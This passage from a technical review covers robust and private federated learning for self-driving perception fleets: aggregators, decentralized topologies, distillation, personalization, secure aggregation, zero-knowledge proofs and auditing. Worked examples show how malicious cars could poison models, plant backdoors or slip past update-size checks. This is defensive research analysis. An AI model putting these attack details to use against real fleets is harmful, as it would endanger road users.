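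Byz-VR-MARINA likewise needs every car to take part in every round. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement for most rounds by clipping, in which the server shortens any reported change longer than a limit proportional to the model's last step. Even if every car sampled for a round is malicious, clipping limits the damage they can do in that round.

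To show why clipping is necessary, Malinovsky and colleagues simulated 20 participants, five of them malicious, and drew four per round. The malicious participants behaved honestly unless they were a majority of the four, in which case they pushed the model back to its starting point. By direct calculation, they have a majority in only 3.2% of rounds. Those rounds were enough to keep the model at its starting point without clipping, but with clipping it converged to the right solution. All participants had the same data, though, so the simulation did not include the differences in data that real attackers could exploit.

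The method still needs an occasional large round, with enough cars that the malicious ones cannot exceed the share the aggregator tolerates. If 1,000 of 10,000 cars are malicious and the aggregator tolerates a quarter, at least 4,000 cars have to respond in the same round, and each has to calculate a gradient over all its images. Allouah and colleagues object that the error left by heterogeneity also grows as these rounds become rarer. In the proof, this error is proportional to ζ²/p, where p is the share of rounds that are large, so it is 100 times as large at p = 1% as it would be if every round were large.

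This way of calculating gradients works poorly for neural networks, so Malinovsky and colleagues combined clipping with momentum instead. On handwritten digits, that version did as well as or better than the one without clipping, but they had no proof for it. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) adds an analysis without gradients over all the images and lists realistic Byzantine robustness as a direction for future work.

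### Exchange without a server

If training depends on a single server, it stops for the whole fleet when that server fails. *Ensuring Federated Learning Reliability for Infrastructure-Enhanced Autonomous Driving* (Acar and Sterling, 2023) proposes keeping several copies of the global model, synchronized by a consensus algorithm, so that training can continue if one copy is lost. This protects against outages but not against poisoning, because every copy would contain the same poisoned model.

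Decentralized learning has no server, so the pattern of connections determines how many malicious neighbours each car has. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) simulated 128 participants who learned to recognise handwritten digits and combined their neighbours' models with Krum or a geometric median. Malicious participants sent random weights. When a random 30% of participants were malicious, accuracy with Krum fell from 95% to 87%. In a network with hubs, where a few participants have far more connections than the rest, when the best-connected 25% were malicious, accuracy fell to 5% with Krum and 15% with the geometric median.

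The number of connections explains most of the difference. In an idealised network of this type, the best-connected share b of participants holds about √b of all connection ends. If the top 25% are malicious, they hold half of the connection ends, so about half of an average participant's neighbours are malicious, and at that point every aggregator fails. The top 15% hold 39%, and accuracy was still 89% when they were malicious. On the road, a roadside unit at a busy junction could be such a hub. Random weights are a crude attack, and a subtler one might succeed with fewer hubs.

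*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) proposes RPEL, a protocol that avoids hubs by giving each car new, randomly chosen neighbours in every round. Each car takes a training step with momentum, requests the current models of its s neighbours, and combines them with its own using a robust aggregator. Cars accept only models they have requested, so an attacker cannot send its model to the whole fleet at once. In a test on small photographs with 20 participants, three of them malicious, requesting six models worked about as well as requesting all 19.

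The required number of requests per round, s, grows only with the logarithm of the fleet's size. When El Mrini and colleagues simulated 100,000 participants, 10% of them malicious, 30 requests per round were enough to give every honest participant a mostly honest sample for 200 rounds. But the margin is small. The chance of drawing 16 or more malicious cars among 30 is about 3.7 in a billion, but 90,000 honest cars draw 200 times each, so the chance that at least one of them draws a malicious majority is 6%. Over 1,000 rounds, it is 28%. If 20% of the fleet were malicious, honest cars would draw a malicious majority more than 800 times in 200 rounds. A car that does so can also pass a corrupted model on to others.

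RPEL saves traffic only compared with a fleet in which every car contacts every other. If each car downloads a 100-megabyte model from s = 15 others, it receives 1.5 gigabytes per round, which takes 50 minutes at 4 megabits per second. With a server, it would download 100 megabytes and upload the same amount. The protocol also assumes a common clock and that any car can reach any other equally easily. That is plausible over the internet, but with short-range radio a car can only ask those nearby, so an attacker can park close to the cars it wants to influence.

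### What to log and what to simulate

For each round, the server should record which cars it selected and how, which replied and when, and which version of the model each had trained from. It should also log the compression settings, the prescribed number and size of local steps, and every update it clipped or rejected. The server should record arrival times from its own clock, since a malicious car can report false times. With these records, the developer can discard a round when too few cars reply. The developer must still assume how many of the selected cars are malicious, because the number cannot be confirmed from the logs.

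The logs should also break reply rates down by weather, road type and time of day, as far as privacy rules allow. If cars in snow reply half as often as others, the developer can draw more of them, although the calculation for a uniform draw then no longer applies. The developer should also check unusually reliable cars. If cars reply 40% of the time on average, a car with that rate would answer 12 requests in a row with a probability of about 1 in 60,000. A car that does so may belong to an attacker, or it may usually be parked where the wi-fi is good.

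Simulations should replay connection records from real cars instead of dropping participants at random, and let attackers choose when to respond. They also need to combine the measures the fleet will use, because each proof covers only some of them. Allouah and colleagues' theorem and Malinovsky and colleagues' theorem both cover sampling, but only the first covers local steps, only the second covers compression, and neither covers late updates.

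To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of training runs fail, a developer needs about 300 simulated runs without a failure. At 72 hours each, as for Deformable DETR, that takes almost two and a half years on one processor. Simulating only which vehicles are drawn and which reply takes much less computation because it requires no training, and it is enough to show how often the malicious share exceeds what the aggregator tolerates. The developer can then reserve full training runs for measuring what attackers achieve in the worst of those rounds.

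## Fleets with different countries, sensors and car generations

Even with perfect connections, participants would differ in ways that affect training. A car in Norway may record snow that a car in Spain never encounters, and next year's model may have different cameras and a faster computer. To deal with such differences, the chipmaker NVIDIA trains driving models across national borders, and the Swedish research institute RISE works with Zenseact on learning across cars and car generations. Their published accounts mention no tests with malicious participants.

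### Cross-border training at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's driving team collects data in several countries, and laws in China, the European Union and Korea limit transfers abroad. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes the platform the team built in response. Two training sites keep their own data and exchange model weights through a server in Japan. The platform has been in production for over a year, and about 30 data scientists use it.

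They have released a dozen models, including some that detect traffic lights and signs or predict the car's path, and one that recognises whether another vehicle's door is open. NVIDIA reports that most of the models do as well as locally trained ones or better, but gives no scores. In its one example, a model trained in the United States recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the shared model also read the "80" and the "12" on it. The company expects shared training to help in situations that are rare in any one country, even where average scores hardly improve, but it does not report the separate results for those situations that would be needed to confirm this.

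The server accepts updates from the two sites in turn, so that their gradients don't conflict. As in asynchronous learning, a robust aggregator would therefore have nothing to compare each update with. Combining both updates would not help much, because when two participants disagree, no rule can identify the wrong one. The site that trains last may also have more influence, since its training can overwrite some of what the model learned at the other.

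Both sites work for the same company, so sabotage is less likely than in a fleet of customers' cars. A labelling bug at one site is a more realistic danger, and its errors would go straight into the shared model. The faults NVIDIA describes are technical. Some training jobs stopped without explanation. Engineers traced the failures to network outages of five to ten minutes and added a way to resume the jobs.

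### Car generations at RISE and Zenseact

Zenseact's Federated Fleet Learning project with Volvo Cars and AI Sweden began in 2023 and was due to end in the first half of 2026. One aim, according to AI Sweden, was to find out how much computing power and storage the next generation of cars would need to train models on board. A newer project, DREAM, brings together RISE, Zenseact, AI Sweden and the software company Scaleout. It runs from September 2025 to August 2027, according to Vinnova's project record, *DREAM* (2025). Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, pays for half of the project.

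RISE's *DREAM* puts the total budget at 15.8 million kronor. The partners plan to collect a large data set with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles and to train mainly on unlabelled recordings. In this self-supervised learning, a model might be trained to predict a hidden part of an image. The partners also want to transfer knowledge to a new model when the vehicle platform changes. RISE's advertisement for a master's thesis, *Knowledge Transfer and Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Object Detection Models*, explains that new sensors and hardware often require a new model, and that collecting new data each time is slow and expensive. The thesis was to start by September 2026, so this work was still at an early stage.

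In November 2026, RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* introduced a new research paper by RISE and Zenseact. The paper explores how cars can detect obstacles with cameras, train together without sending images to a data centre, and transfer knowledge between car generations. The two partners also have a smaller project, DART, with the team behind NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source software that NVIDIA's platform uses. According to Vinnova's *DART2* (2026), the project's second phase has a budget of about one million kronor and runs for a year, until June 2027, to test self-supervised learning and knowledge transfer between organisations.

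RISE promises "robust, trustworthy" AI from *DART* but names no attack that the models should withstand. In this field, "robust" often means only that training stays stable when participants' data differ. *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an announcement from the Italian research group HABES, uses the word this way for ten simulated cars. Garg and colleagues tested poisoning on Zenseact's open data set in 2024, but the descriptions of DREAM and DART do not mention continuing that work.

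### How participants differ

Fleets differ most visibly in the scenes and weather they record. In *FedCKA*, Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar (2026) divided a public data set by place, weather and time of day. On average, its training scenes from Singapore contain three times as many labelled motorcycles as those from Boston, but less than half as many cars.

Companies also label the same scene differently. One may draw a single box around a cyclist and the bicycle, and another may draw two. Whichever convention the shared model learns, its output will count as a mistake under the other company's labels. Label quality varies too. *CLFTv2* (2026) compares driving data from the United States, Estonia and Sweden, and describes the American labels as the most reliable because people checked them by hand.

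The same image can correspond to different distances depending on where the camera is mounted. A point on a flat road at distance d from a camera at height h appears below the horizon at an angle whose tangent is h/d. Suppose a model learned to judge distance with a camera 1.3 metres above the road, and a van uses it with a camera at 2.5 metres. The model would place a pedestrian 20 metres away at 20 × 1.3/2.5 = 10.4 metres, and the van would brake too early. A model trained at the van's camera height would make the opposite error in a car with the lower camera, placing the same pedestrian at about 38 metres. Averaging honest updates from both vehicles might produce a model that works well for neither.

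Cars without enough computing power can't help train the shared model. If only the newest cars can, the model learns little from places where people mostly drive old ones. *FEDEXCHANGE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small computer such as NVIDIA's Jetson Nano can barely train even a compact object detector. The paper's method therefore freezes the large part of the network that extracts features from the image, and trains only the part that draws boxes around objects. Training the whole network would take about seven times as much memory and three times as much communication.

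Model architecture sets a harder limit because federated averaging works weight by weight. If last year's model has 10 million weights and this year's has 25 million, the two can't be averaged.

### Learning from predictions

Knowledge distillation avoids this problem because the models share predictions and keep their weights to themselves. A new model, the student, learns to imitate one or more existing models, the teachers. In a fleet this could work as follows:

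1. Each participant trains its own model on its own data.
2. The server chooses a set of images that everyone may see. They need no labels.
3. Each model makes a prediction for every image, such as 70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist and 5% shadow.
4. The server averages the predictions for each image and trains the student to match them.

To match them, the student usually minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ q(c) · ln p(c)

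where q(c) is the teachers' average probability for class c, p(c) is the student's, and the sum runs over the classes. It is smallest when p equals q. The student thus also learns that this pedestrian looks more like a cyclist than like a shadow, which a plain label would not reveal.

*FedS2R* (2025) uses distillation to combine models that classify every pixel of a road scene. The combined model learns only from the participants' predictions on unlabelled images. *FedE2E* (2026) takes a similar single-round approach to end-to-end driving and tests it in closed loop, where the model's steering determines which images it receives next.

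A student model does not always match its teacher after distillation. *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) compares ten versions of distillation on three-dimensional models and scans of single objects. With ten easy classes, every student scored within 0.3 percentage points of the teacher's 95.4%. On a harder collection, the teacher scored 79.5% and eight of the students scored about 75%, but one scored only 3.9%. The easy test did not reveal this weakness, so a carmaker would have to test each transfer on the new car's own sensors and roads.

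Distillation also lets a participant manipulate training by sending false predictions, without touching any model weights. In *Federated Deep Learning Meets Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), cars and roadside sensors send a server their predicted boxes and the uncertainty of each. The server returns a weighted average, which the cars use for training. Suppose the server weights each report by one over the square of its stated uncertainty. Nine cars place a pedestrian at 0 metres, each with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and a malicious tenth claims 3 metres with an uncertainty of 0.05 metres. The nine have a weight of 4 each and the tenth has 400, so the average is 2.75 metres.

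In one respect, predictions are easier to defend than weights, because the server holds the images and people can check a sample of the predictions. The choice of images also limits what an attacker can teach the student. False predictions on images of wet roads may teach it to mistake water for dry road, but a trigger that appears in none of the images should be much harder to pass on. If participants supply the images, however, an attacker can add some that contain the trigger. The choice of images also limits what honest participants can teach, since the student will learn little about snow from images without it.

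A student model can also inherit a fault from a poisoned teacher model, perhaps years after the malicious car has left the fleet. The developer's records of who influenced each model therefore have to include its teachers and their teachers.

### Three cars from the snow

In a project brief with Zenseact as the industrial partner, the Swedish research programme WASP (2021) was already asking how to ensure that aggregation adequately captures rare traffic behaviour. Robust aggregators make it harder to capture such behaviour.

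Suppose nine honest cars propose a change to one weight. Six send 0.1, and three from snowy regions send 0.9. The mean is (6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9)/9, or about 0.37, but the median is 0.1, the same as if all nine had sent 0.1. For the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, the result depends on how many bad cars the server allows for.

| Bad cars the server allows for | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
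| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A server prepared for three bad cars discards all the snow experience.

If the fleet combines the cars' proposed changes by taking their median, more training may not recover what the three snow cars learned. Some weights may matter only in snow, so the other six cars propose no change to them. The median change to those weights is then zero in every round, however long training lasts. If each snow car proposes to go all the way to the right value, the average closes a third of the remaining distance in each round, and 98% of the original distance within ten rounds. This fits the steering study's MNIST test, in which participants with different digits learned nothing.

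Distillation has the same weakness if the server takes the median of the predictions. If six teachers give a snow-covered kerb a probability of 0.1 and three give it 0.9, the median is 0.1. Weighting the teachers by confidence doesn't help, since the two predictions are equally confident.

### When a plain average does better

Plain averaging can beat robust aggregators when attackers only falsify labels and honest participants' data differ strongly. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to training without a server. In these attacks, participants with false labels still train and send their models as the protocol requires.

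Adding a tenth car to the snow example shows how this can happen. If its false labels lead it to send −0.9, the average of the ten values is 0.24 and the median is 0.1. The average is closer to the honest mean of 0.37 because the attack shifts it less than ignoring the snow shifts the median. If the tenth car can send any value and sends −10, the average falls to −0.67 and the median is much closer. In this example, the average is closer only while the bad value stays between about −2.3 and 3.

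The theorem likewise requires a limit on how far false labels can move a gradient. When that limit is of the same order as the honest participants' own disagreement ξ, the squared gradient that remains after long training is of the order

- δ² · ξ² for the weighted mean
- δ_max² · ξ² for the best robust aggregators of a common type

where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network and δ_max is the largest poisoned share in any honest participant's neighbourhood. If one participant in ten has false labels but makes up a third of somebody's neighbourhood, the second expression is 11 times the first. (The constants in front of the two may differ, so this is only a rough guide.)

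Peng and colleagues name three situations in which the weighted mean can win, all of which also require strongly differing data:

- the poisoned share is higher around some honest participant than in the network as a whole;
- some honest participants can reach the others only through poisoned ones;
- honest participants have few links to one another, and the poisoned share around some of them is high.

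Each situation had ten participants, one of which reversed its labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. When every participant held different classes of images, the weighted mean was the best rule or among the best. When the images were evenly mixed, the weighted mean had no advantage. In the third situation, robust aggregators did better.

A carmaker could rely on this result only if its software prevented car owners from sending anything but honestly computed updates. The result also concerns attacks that make a model worse in general, but the attackers in the road-condition tests had a specific target, and their false labels did serious damage under plain averaging.

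### Mixing and grouping

Mixing updates before aggregation can preserve more of what the minority of cars learned. Suppose the server uses bucketing, splitting the nine cars randomly into three groups of three and taking the median of the group averages. All three snow cars land in the same group in only 3 of 84 equally likely arrangements. In the other 81, the median is 0.37, the same as the honest mean. However, two malicious cars in different groups can control this result, whereas the ordinary median of nine values withstands four.

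The result of nearest-neighbour mixing depends on how many bad cars the server allows for. If it allows for one and averages the closest eight values, the median after mixing is 0.30. If it allows for three and averages the closest six, the median is 0.1 again, so mixing does not help here when the server must guard against as many bad cars as there are cars that have driven in snow.

Clustering puts similar cars together and gives each group its own aggregator. In a group of their own, the three snow cars have a median of 0.9, but two malicious cars would be enough to take over that group. If a fleet of 2,000 cars, 10% of them malicious, were divided at random into 400 groups of five, three or four groups on average would have a malicious majority. Attackers who can choose their group, for example by sending updates that resemble those from snow cars, could gain a majority in more groups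 than random assignment would give them.

In FEDEXCHANGE, the server sorts the participants' models into two clusters by the angle between their weights. In some rounds it averages all the models, and in others it sends each participant a model from the other cluster, so that a model trained in sunshine continues its training in rain. Yuan and colleagues report up to 1.6 times the score of earlier methods in difficult conditions such as rain. In an exchange round, however, a malicious participant's model goes to another participant without aggregation, so the server would have to check each model before passing it on.

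### Models that are partly personal

A single value of 0.37 suits neither the six cars that want 0.1 nor the three that want 0.9. Personalized models let participants keep some weights to themselves. Verhoog and colleagues choose these weights by running the same ten images through the previous shared model and the participant's newly trained one. For each layer, they list how similar every pair of images looks to the first model (K) and to the second (L), and compare the two lists after subtracting their averages:

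CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the fraction lies between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 0.25, the participant keeps the layer local. The server averages each remaining layer over the participants that share it.

They tested this with five participants, each holding all the data for one combination of place, weather and light. The table shows the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model finds and locates objects.

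| Training | Boston, clear day | Boston, rainy day | Singapore, day | Singapore, clear night | Singapore, rainy night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Each participant alone | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Federated averaging | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Partly personal models | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

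Federated averaging helped the two participants with night scenes, who had little data, but made results much worse for the other three. The partly personal models did better than training alone for all five. With a stricter threshold of 0.05, participants kept only 0.7% of the weights personal, yet the average score was 0.60. Much of the harm from plain averaging may therefore have come from a few badly matched layers rather than a deep conflict between what driving in Boston and Singapore requires of a model.

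The method added 2.7% to the training time and hardly reduced data traffic. It also needs reliable labels in every car, which new recordings do not have. Verhoog and colleagues left unreliable participants to future work, although personalization also affects how much influence they have. An attacker cannot directly change a layer that an honest car keeps to itself. But if three of five participants keep a layer and the other two share it, a malicious participant in that pair contributes half of the layer's average.

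Each model also has to work outside the conditions it adapted to, because a car in Boston can drive through sunshine and rain on the same day. The model for clear days in Boston scored 0.60 in Boston's rain, slightly less than the rain model's 0.63, but 0.47 on rainy nights in Singapore.

### Scores for each region and sensor set

An overall score can hide a model's failure in a whole region. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, a person detector trained with federated averaging scored 30.57 on average across all data sets but only 13.58 on one. In Verhoog and colleagues' test, three of the 150 scenes were from rainy nights in Singapore. If the personal model's score on those three scenes fell from 0.50 to zero, its average would drop by 0.01, about as much as it varied between repeated training runs.

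Those three scenes last 20 seconds each, so the score for rainy nights comes from one minute of driving. Reliable figures for small groups require far more data. Suppose a carmaker sells in 14 countries, uses three sensor sets and distinguishes four conditions (clear day, night, rain and snow), which makes 168 combinations. To be 95% confident that all 168 measured error rates are within five percentage points of the true rates, the carmaker would need about 1,760 independent images per combination, or nearly 300,000 in total, according to the Hoeffding formula used earlier for judging updates.

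Comparing a new release with the old one is harder still. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a release that is exactly as good as the old one will seem worse in about eight of the 168 combinations. A stricter limit would prevent most false alarms but miss more real declines unless the carmaker collected more images.

Personalized models multiply this work. NVIDIA chose a single global model partly because separate models for each country would require more approvals. If the carmaker had a separate model for each combination of country and sensor set, it would have 42 models, and monthly releases would require 504 assessments a year instead of 12. Because cars cross borders, each model would need results for all 14 countries and four conditions, so each monthly release would require 2,352 results instead of 168.

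Personalizing by sensor set alone would take much less work. The carmaker would have three models and 36 assessments a year. It would still need only 168 results per release, since it has to test every sensor set in every country anyway. A car also keeps its sensors when it crosses a border, so it would never have to switch models on the road.

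## Checking a model when data and updates are hidden

A robust aggregator needs access to the individual updates to drop or outweigh a harmful one. Privacy may rule out that access, because an update can reveal the images used to compute it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that researchers have reconstructed training data from gradients alone. The usual remedy is secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates and therefore also hides any sign that one of them is harmful.

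### Masks that cancel

Suppose cars A, B and C are adding up their changes to one weight, which are 5, 7 and 6 in some small unit. They calculate modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair shares a secret random number: 62 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One car in the pair adds the number to its change and the other subtracts it.

| Car | Change | Masks | Sent to the server |
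|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +62 +35 | 2 |
| B | 7 | −62 +81 | 26 |
| C | 6 | −35 −81 | 90 |

The three numbers sent add up to 118. Only the last two digits count, which gives 18, the sum of the true changes. To anyone who doesn't know the masks, the 2 from car A could stand for any change from 0 to 99.

If car C is malicious and submits a change of 60, it sends 44 instead of 90, and 44 looks no more suspicious than 90. The total rises to 72, but the server can't tell which car caused the rise, so it can't take a median or apply Multi-Krum.

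Masks also cause trouble when a car loses its connection. If C drops out after the cars have agreed on their masks, 35 and 81 no longer cancel. The cars therefore give one another shares of their secrets beforehand, so that the others can help the server remove the leftover masks. A malicious car can exploit this step by using inconsistent masks, which make the total meaningless. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *SealAgg* that secure aggregation also does not stop a dishonest server from altering the sum.

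### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. *VeilFL* (2026), a scheme for anonymous but accountable participants, includes a simple example in its enrolment step. A participant has a secret number u and publishes J = K^u, where K is public. The arithmetic is of a kind in which nobody can feasibly work back from J to u. To prove that it knows u, the participant

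1. picks a random number a and computes T = K^a;
2. computes a challenge c by hashing T together with the public statement, so that it can't pick a convenient c;
3. sends c and z = a + cu.

The verifier recovers T as K^z · J^(−c) and checks that it hashes to the same c. The random value a hides u, and a participant that doesn't know u has practically no chance of finding a z that passes.

Lycklama's team, at ETH Zurich, uses proofs of this family to limit the size of hidden updates. For every value w in its update, a car sends a commitment

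g^w · h^r

where r is the mask and g and h are public. The commitment hides w, but the car can't later pretend that it contained a different value. Multiplying two commitments adds up their contents, so the server can combine all the commitments and unlock only the total. The car also proves that each w lies in a permitted range, for instance that it fits into eight bits.

Limiting the overall size of an update requires a proof about the sum of its squared values, but in modular arithmetic a large sum can wrap around to a small one. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and a car submits the values 10 and 1. Their squares add up to 101, which counts as 0, so a large update passes as an empty one. RoFL therefore also makes the car prove that each value is small.

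*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the participants check one another using secret sharing. For example, car A hides a 5 in the line 5 + 3x and gives three receivers one value each, 8, 11 and 14, taken at x = 1, 2 and 3. Car B hides a 7 in 7 + 2x and gives the same receivers 9, 11 and 13. One share of a secret reveals nothing about it. But if each receiver adds its two shares, the sums are 17, 22 and 27, and any two of these determine the line 12 + 5x, and so the total of the two secrets, 12.

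Each car in EIFFeL splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into such shares. The other cars check the proof on their shares, and the server combines their answers with an error-correcting code, which gives the right result even if some answers are false. The server then drops the updates that failed, and the cars add up only the shares of the rest. This works if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. In RoFL, a single invalid update forces the server to abandon the round, according to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, so one car that keeps sending invalid updates could block training.

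EIFFeL's other advantage is that it can enforce any rule that checks one update at a time and can be written as arithmetic. For example, the server might require an update to point in roughly the same direction as one it computed from public data. EIFFeL can't use Krum or the median, because they compare updates with one another.

### What the proofs cost

The systems in the table ran on different hardware, so small differences between their results mean little. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines secure aggregation and size limits in three exchanges of messages.

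| System | Values per update | Computing time per participant | Data per participant and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 262,000 | 154 s | 51 MB |
| RoFL, checking a random sample | 262,000 | 9 s | about 51 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 1,000 | 1.3 s | 13.3 MB |
| EIFFeL, 100 participants | 10,000 | 11 s | 132 MB |
| Armadillo | about 1,000 | 1.1 s | 0.17 MB |
| Armadillo | about 16,000 | 15 s | 0.66 MB |

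The first row is the closest in size to the steering network, which has 317,729 weights. On a weaker machine with two processors, the same proof took about eight minutes. The server needed another 19 seconds per participant to check it. RoFL's computing time and data transfer grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a car training YOLOv8, which has 68 million weights, would compute for about 11 hours and send 13 gigabytes per round.

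Checking a random sample of the values instead of all of them saves most of the checking time. The server chooses the sample after the cars have committed to their values. If at least 0.5% of the values break the limit, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing all of them to one in 100 million, however large the model is. But an attacker who exceeds the limit in only one of 262,000 weights would escape detection about 99 times in 100. Lycklama and colleagues consider such an attack very hard to carry out, which is plausible but unproven.

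EIFFeL is resource-intensive because every car handles shares from every other car, so it compresses the updates first. For a network with 273,000 weights, it reduced each update to 10,000 values, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

In a simulation with 1,000 participants, one aggregation with Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds, of which about 36 were spent waiting for replies. The best earlier system with the same guarantee needed 9 to 13 exchanges and at least 203 seconds. Armadillo needs fewer exchanges, which suits cars because each exchange is another chance to lose the connection. However, Ma and colleagues designed it for small models and did not try to cover very large ones.

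Computing time may soon stop being the main obstacle. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports computation up to 53 times faster for participants than in RoFL. According to a 2025 summary published by IACR, a cryptology research association, a system called LZKSA generates a proof of the size limit in 0.02 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for RoFL.

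Applying a median or Krum to hidden updates remains harder. *PRoVeFL* (2026) does it by splitting the work among several servers, and the updates stay private unless all the servers collude. Companies told Lycklama's team that they struggle to set up independent servers. Carmakers that train a model together might find this easier, because each could run one server and none would want to share its data with a rival.

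### Small updates from false data

A valid proof shows that an update obeys the stated rule. If a car's owner shows the camera false road signs, the resulting update can still have a normal size, and the car can prove that it does. In the steering experiment, RoFL's limit did not prevent one car from taking over the model.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how well limiting the size of updates protects against backdoors. On handwritten digits, they simulated 3,383 participants, with 30 in each round, one of them malicious. The limit was 1.5 times the median update size. An attacker trying to make the model read every 7 as a 1 succeeded less than 10% of the time, because honest participants had plenty of sevens and kept correcting the model. When the attacker targeted only the European 7 with a crossbar, which is rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A limit tight enough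 to stop this attack would also stop the model from learning rare examples, such as black ice on the road.

The attacker has to be present round after round. If each round draws 30 cars from a fleet of 10,000, an attacker must control about 333 cars to have one selected per round on average. But a company that trains with nine partners takes part in every round.

A stronger kind of proof covers the training itself. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents modular proofs of training for the federated setting. A participant that can prove it trained correctly on data it committed to can't send an arbitrary update. A Byzantine participant could then only falsify its data, and some theoretical guarantees are better against that kind of attack, though the proof wouldn't remove the false signs from the data.

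### The price of hiding each image

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum and the finished model can still reveal something about the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including or leaving out one image changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 1.1.

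Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy this costs when some participants are also malicious. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

for n participants with m examples each, f of them malicious, a model with d weights, and heterogeneity G. The first term is the price of privacy alone, the last is the price of robustness alone, and the middle one arises only when a developer wants both. Halving ε quadruples the first two terms, and doubling every car's data cuts them to a quarter. More data does nothing for the last term.

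With a suitable aggregator, the middle term is f/d times the first, so it hardly matters for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. With a median, the known guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes it f times as large as the first. A developer who wants both privacy and robustness against ten malicious cars would have to allow for ten times the error that privacy causes by itself. The aggregator that Allouah and colleagues use to avoid this extra factor examines every possible group of n − f updates, which is 15,504 groups for 20 cars with five malicious ones and about 17 trillion for 100 cars with ten.

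The theorem applies when participants don't trust the server and have to add the noise themselves. Two 2022 papers that Allouah's group cites had already shown that privacy and robustness can even help each other if the server is trustworthy and only the released model needs protection. Masks are a compromise between these cases. Each car could add a little noise, since only the total would need enough of it, but the server then couldn't inspect the updates.

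The definition also protects less than it seems to for cars, because it covers one item, and a car that passes its owner's house every day may record the house in hundreds of images. ε grows in proportion to the number of images, so an ε of 0.1 for one image becomes 10 for a hundred, which raises e^ε from about 1.1 to about 22,000. Hiding the house would take far more noise, and noise makes it harder for the model to learn from any small group of images, including images of an unusual hazard.

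### What an auditor can still examine

Even without seeing data or updates, an auditor can check some of what happened. Each kind of evidence requires trust in somebody.

Signed updates show who took part in a round. If the cars also commit to their updates, an auditor investigating a fault could later require particular cars to open their commitments, and those cars could not substitute harmless values. In *VeilFL*, a participant proves that its public tag and a hidden commitment contain the same secret number, so it should be possible to hold a car accountable without publishing its owner's name. The auditor has to trust whoever issues the keys and the hardware that stores them in the car.

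Device attestation lets the server refuse updates from altered training software. A protected chip measures the software that is running and signs the result. *PoCoFL* (2026) cites a scheme that uses attestation against Byzantine participants. Both the chip's manufacturer and the carmaker that declares which software is genuine have to be trustworthy. Attestation won't detect a bug in the genuine software or a fake road sign in front of the camera.

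Secure aggregation can also add up the counts of night images that cars might report before a round. Armadillo can easily handle a few dozen such counts. A malicious car can still report a false count within the permitted range, which matters most for rare conditions. If 20 cars in a fleet of 10,000 have 100 images of ice each, and 100 malicious cars each falsely claim 100, the fleet reports 12,000 images of ice but has only 2,000. The auditor would have to trust every car's sensors and counting software, or spot-check cars whose owners agree.

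Another option is to test the shared model on the participants' private data. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), each participant calculates the model's loss on its own examples and proves that the loss is below a threshold without revealing it. The server counts how many participants prove this. This tests the model in places where no test team has been, but the participants choose the examples and supply the labels, so the auditor has to trust both. A malicious participant can pass a bad model or fail a good one. The count also hides rare failures. If the model fails for all 20 cars that have driven on ice, 99.8% of the fleet still passes it.

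With a central test set, the auditor has to trust only the people who collected and labelled it, not the participants. The test gives no information about conditions those people didn't think of. The participants may also want to keep the weights secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof, developed for language models, that hidden weights reach a stated score on public data. A developer could normally train for a test whose data is public, but an auditor could prevent this by publishing the images only after the developer has committed to the weights.

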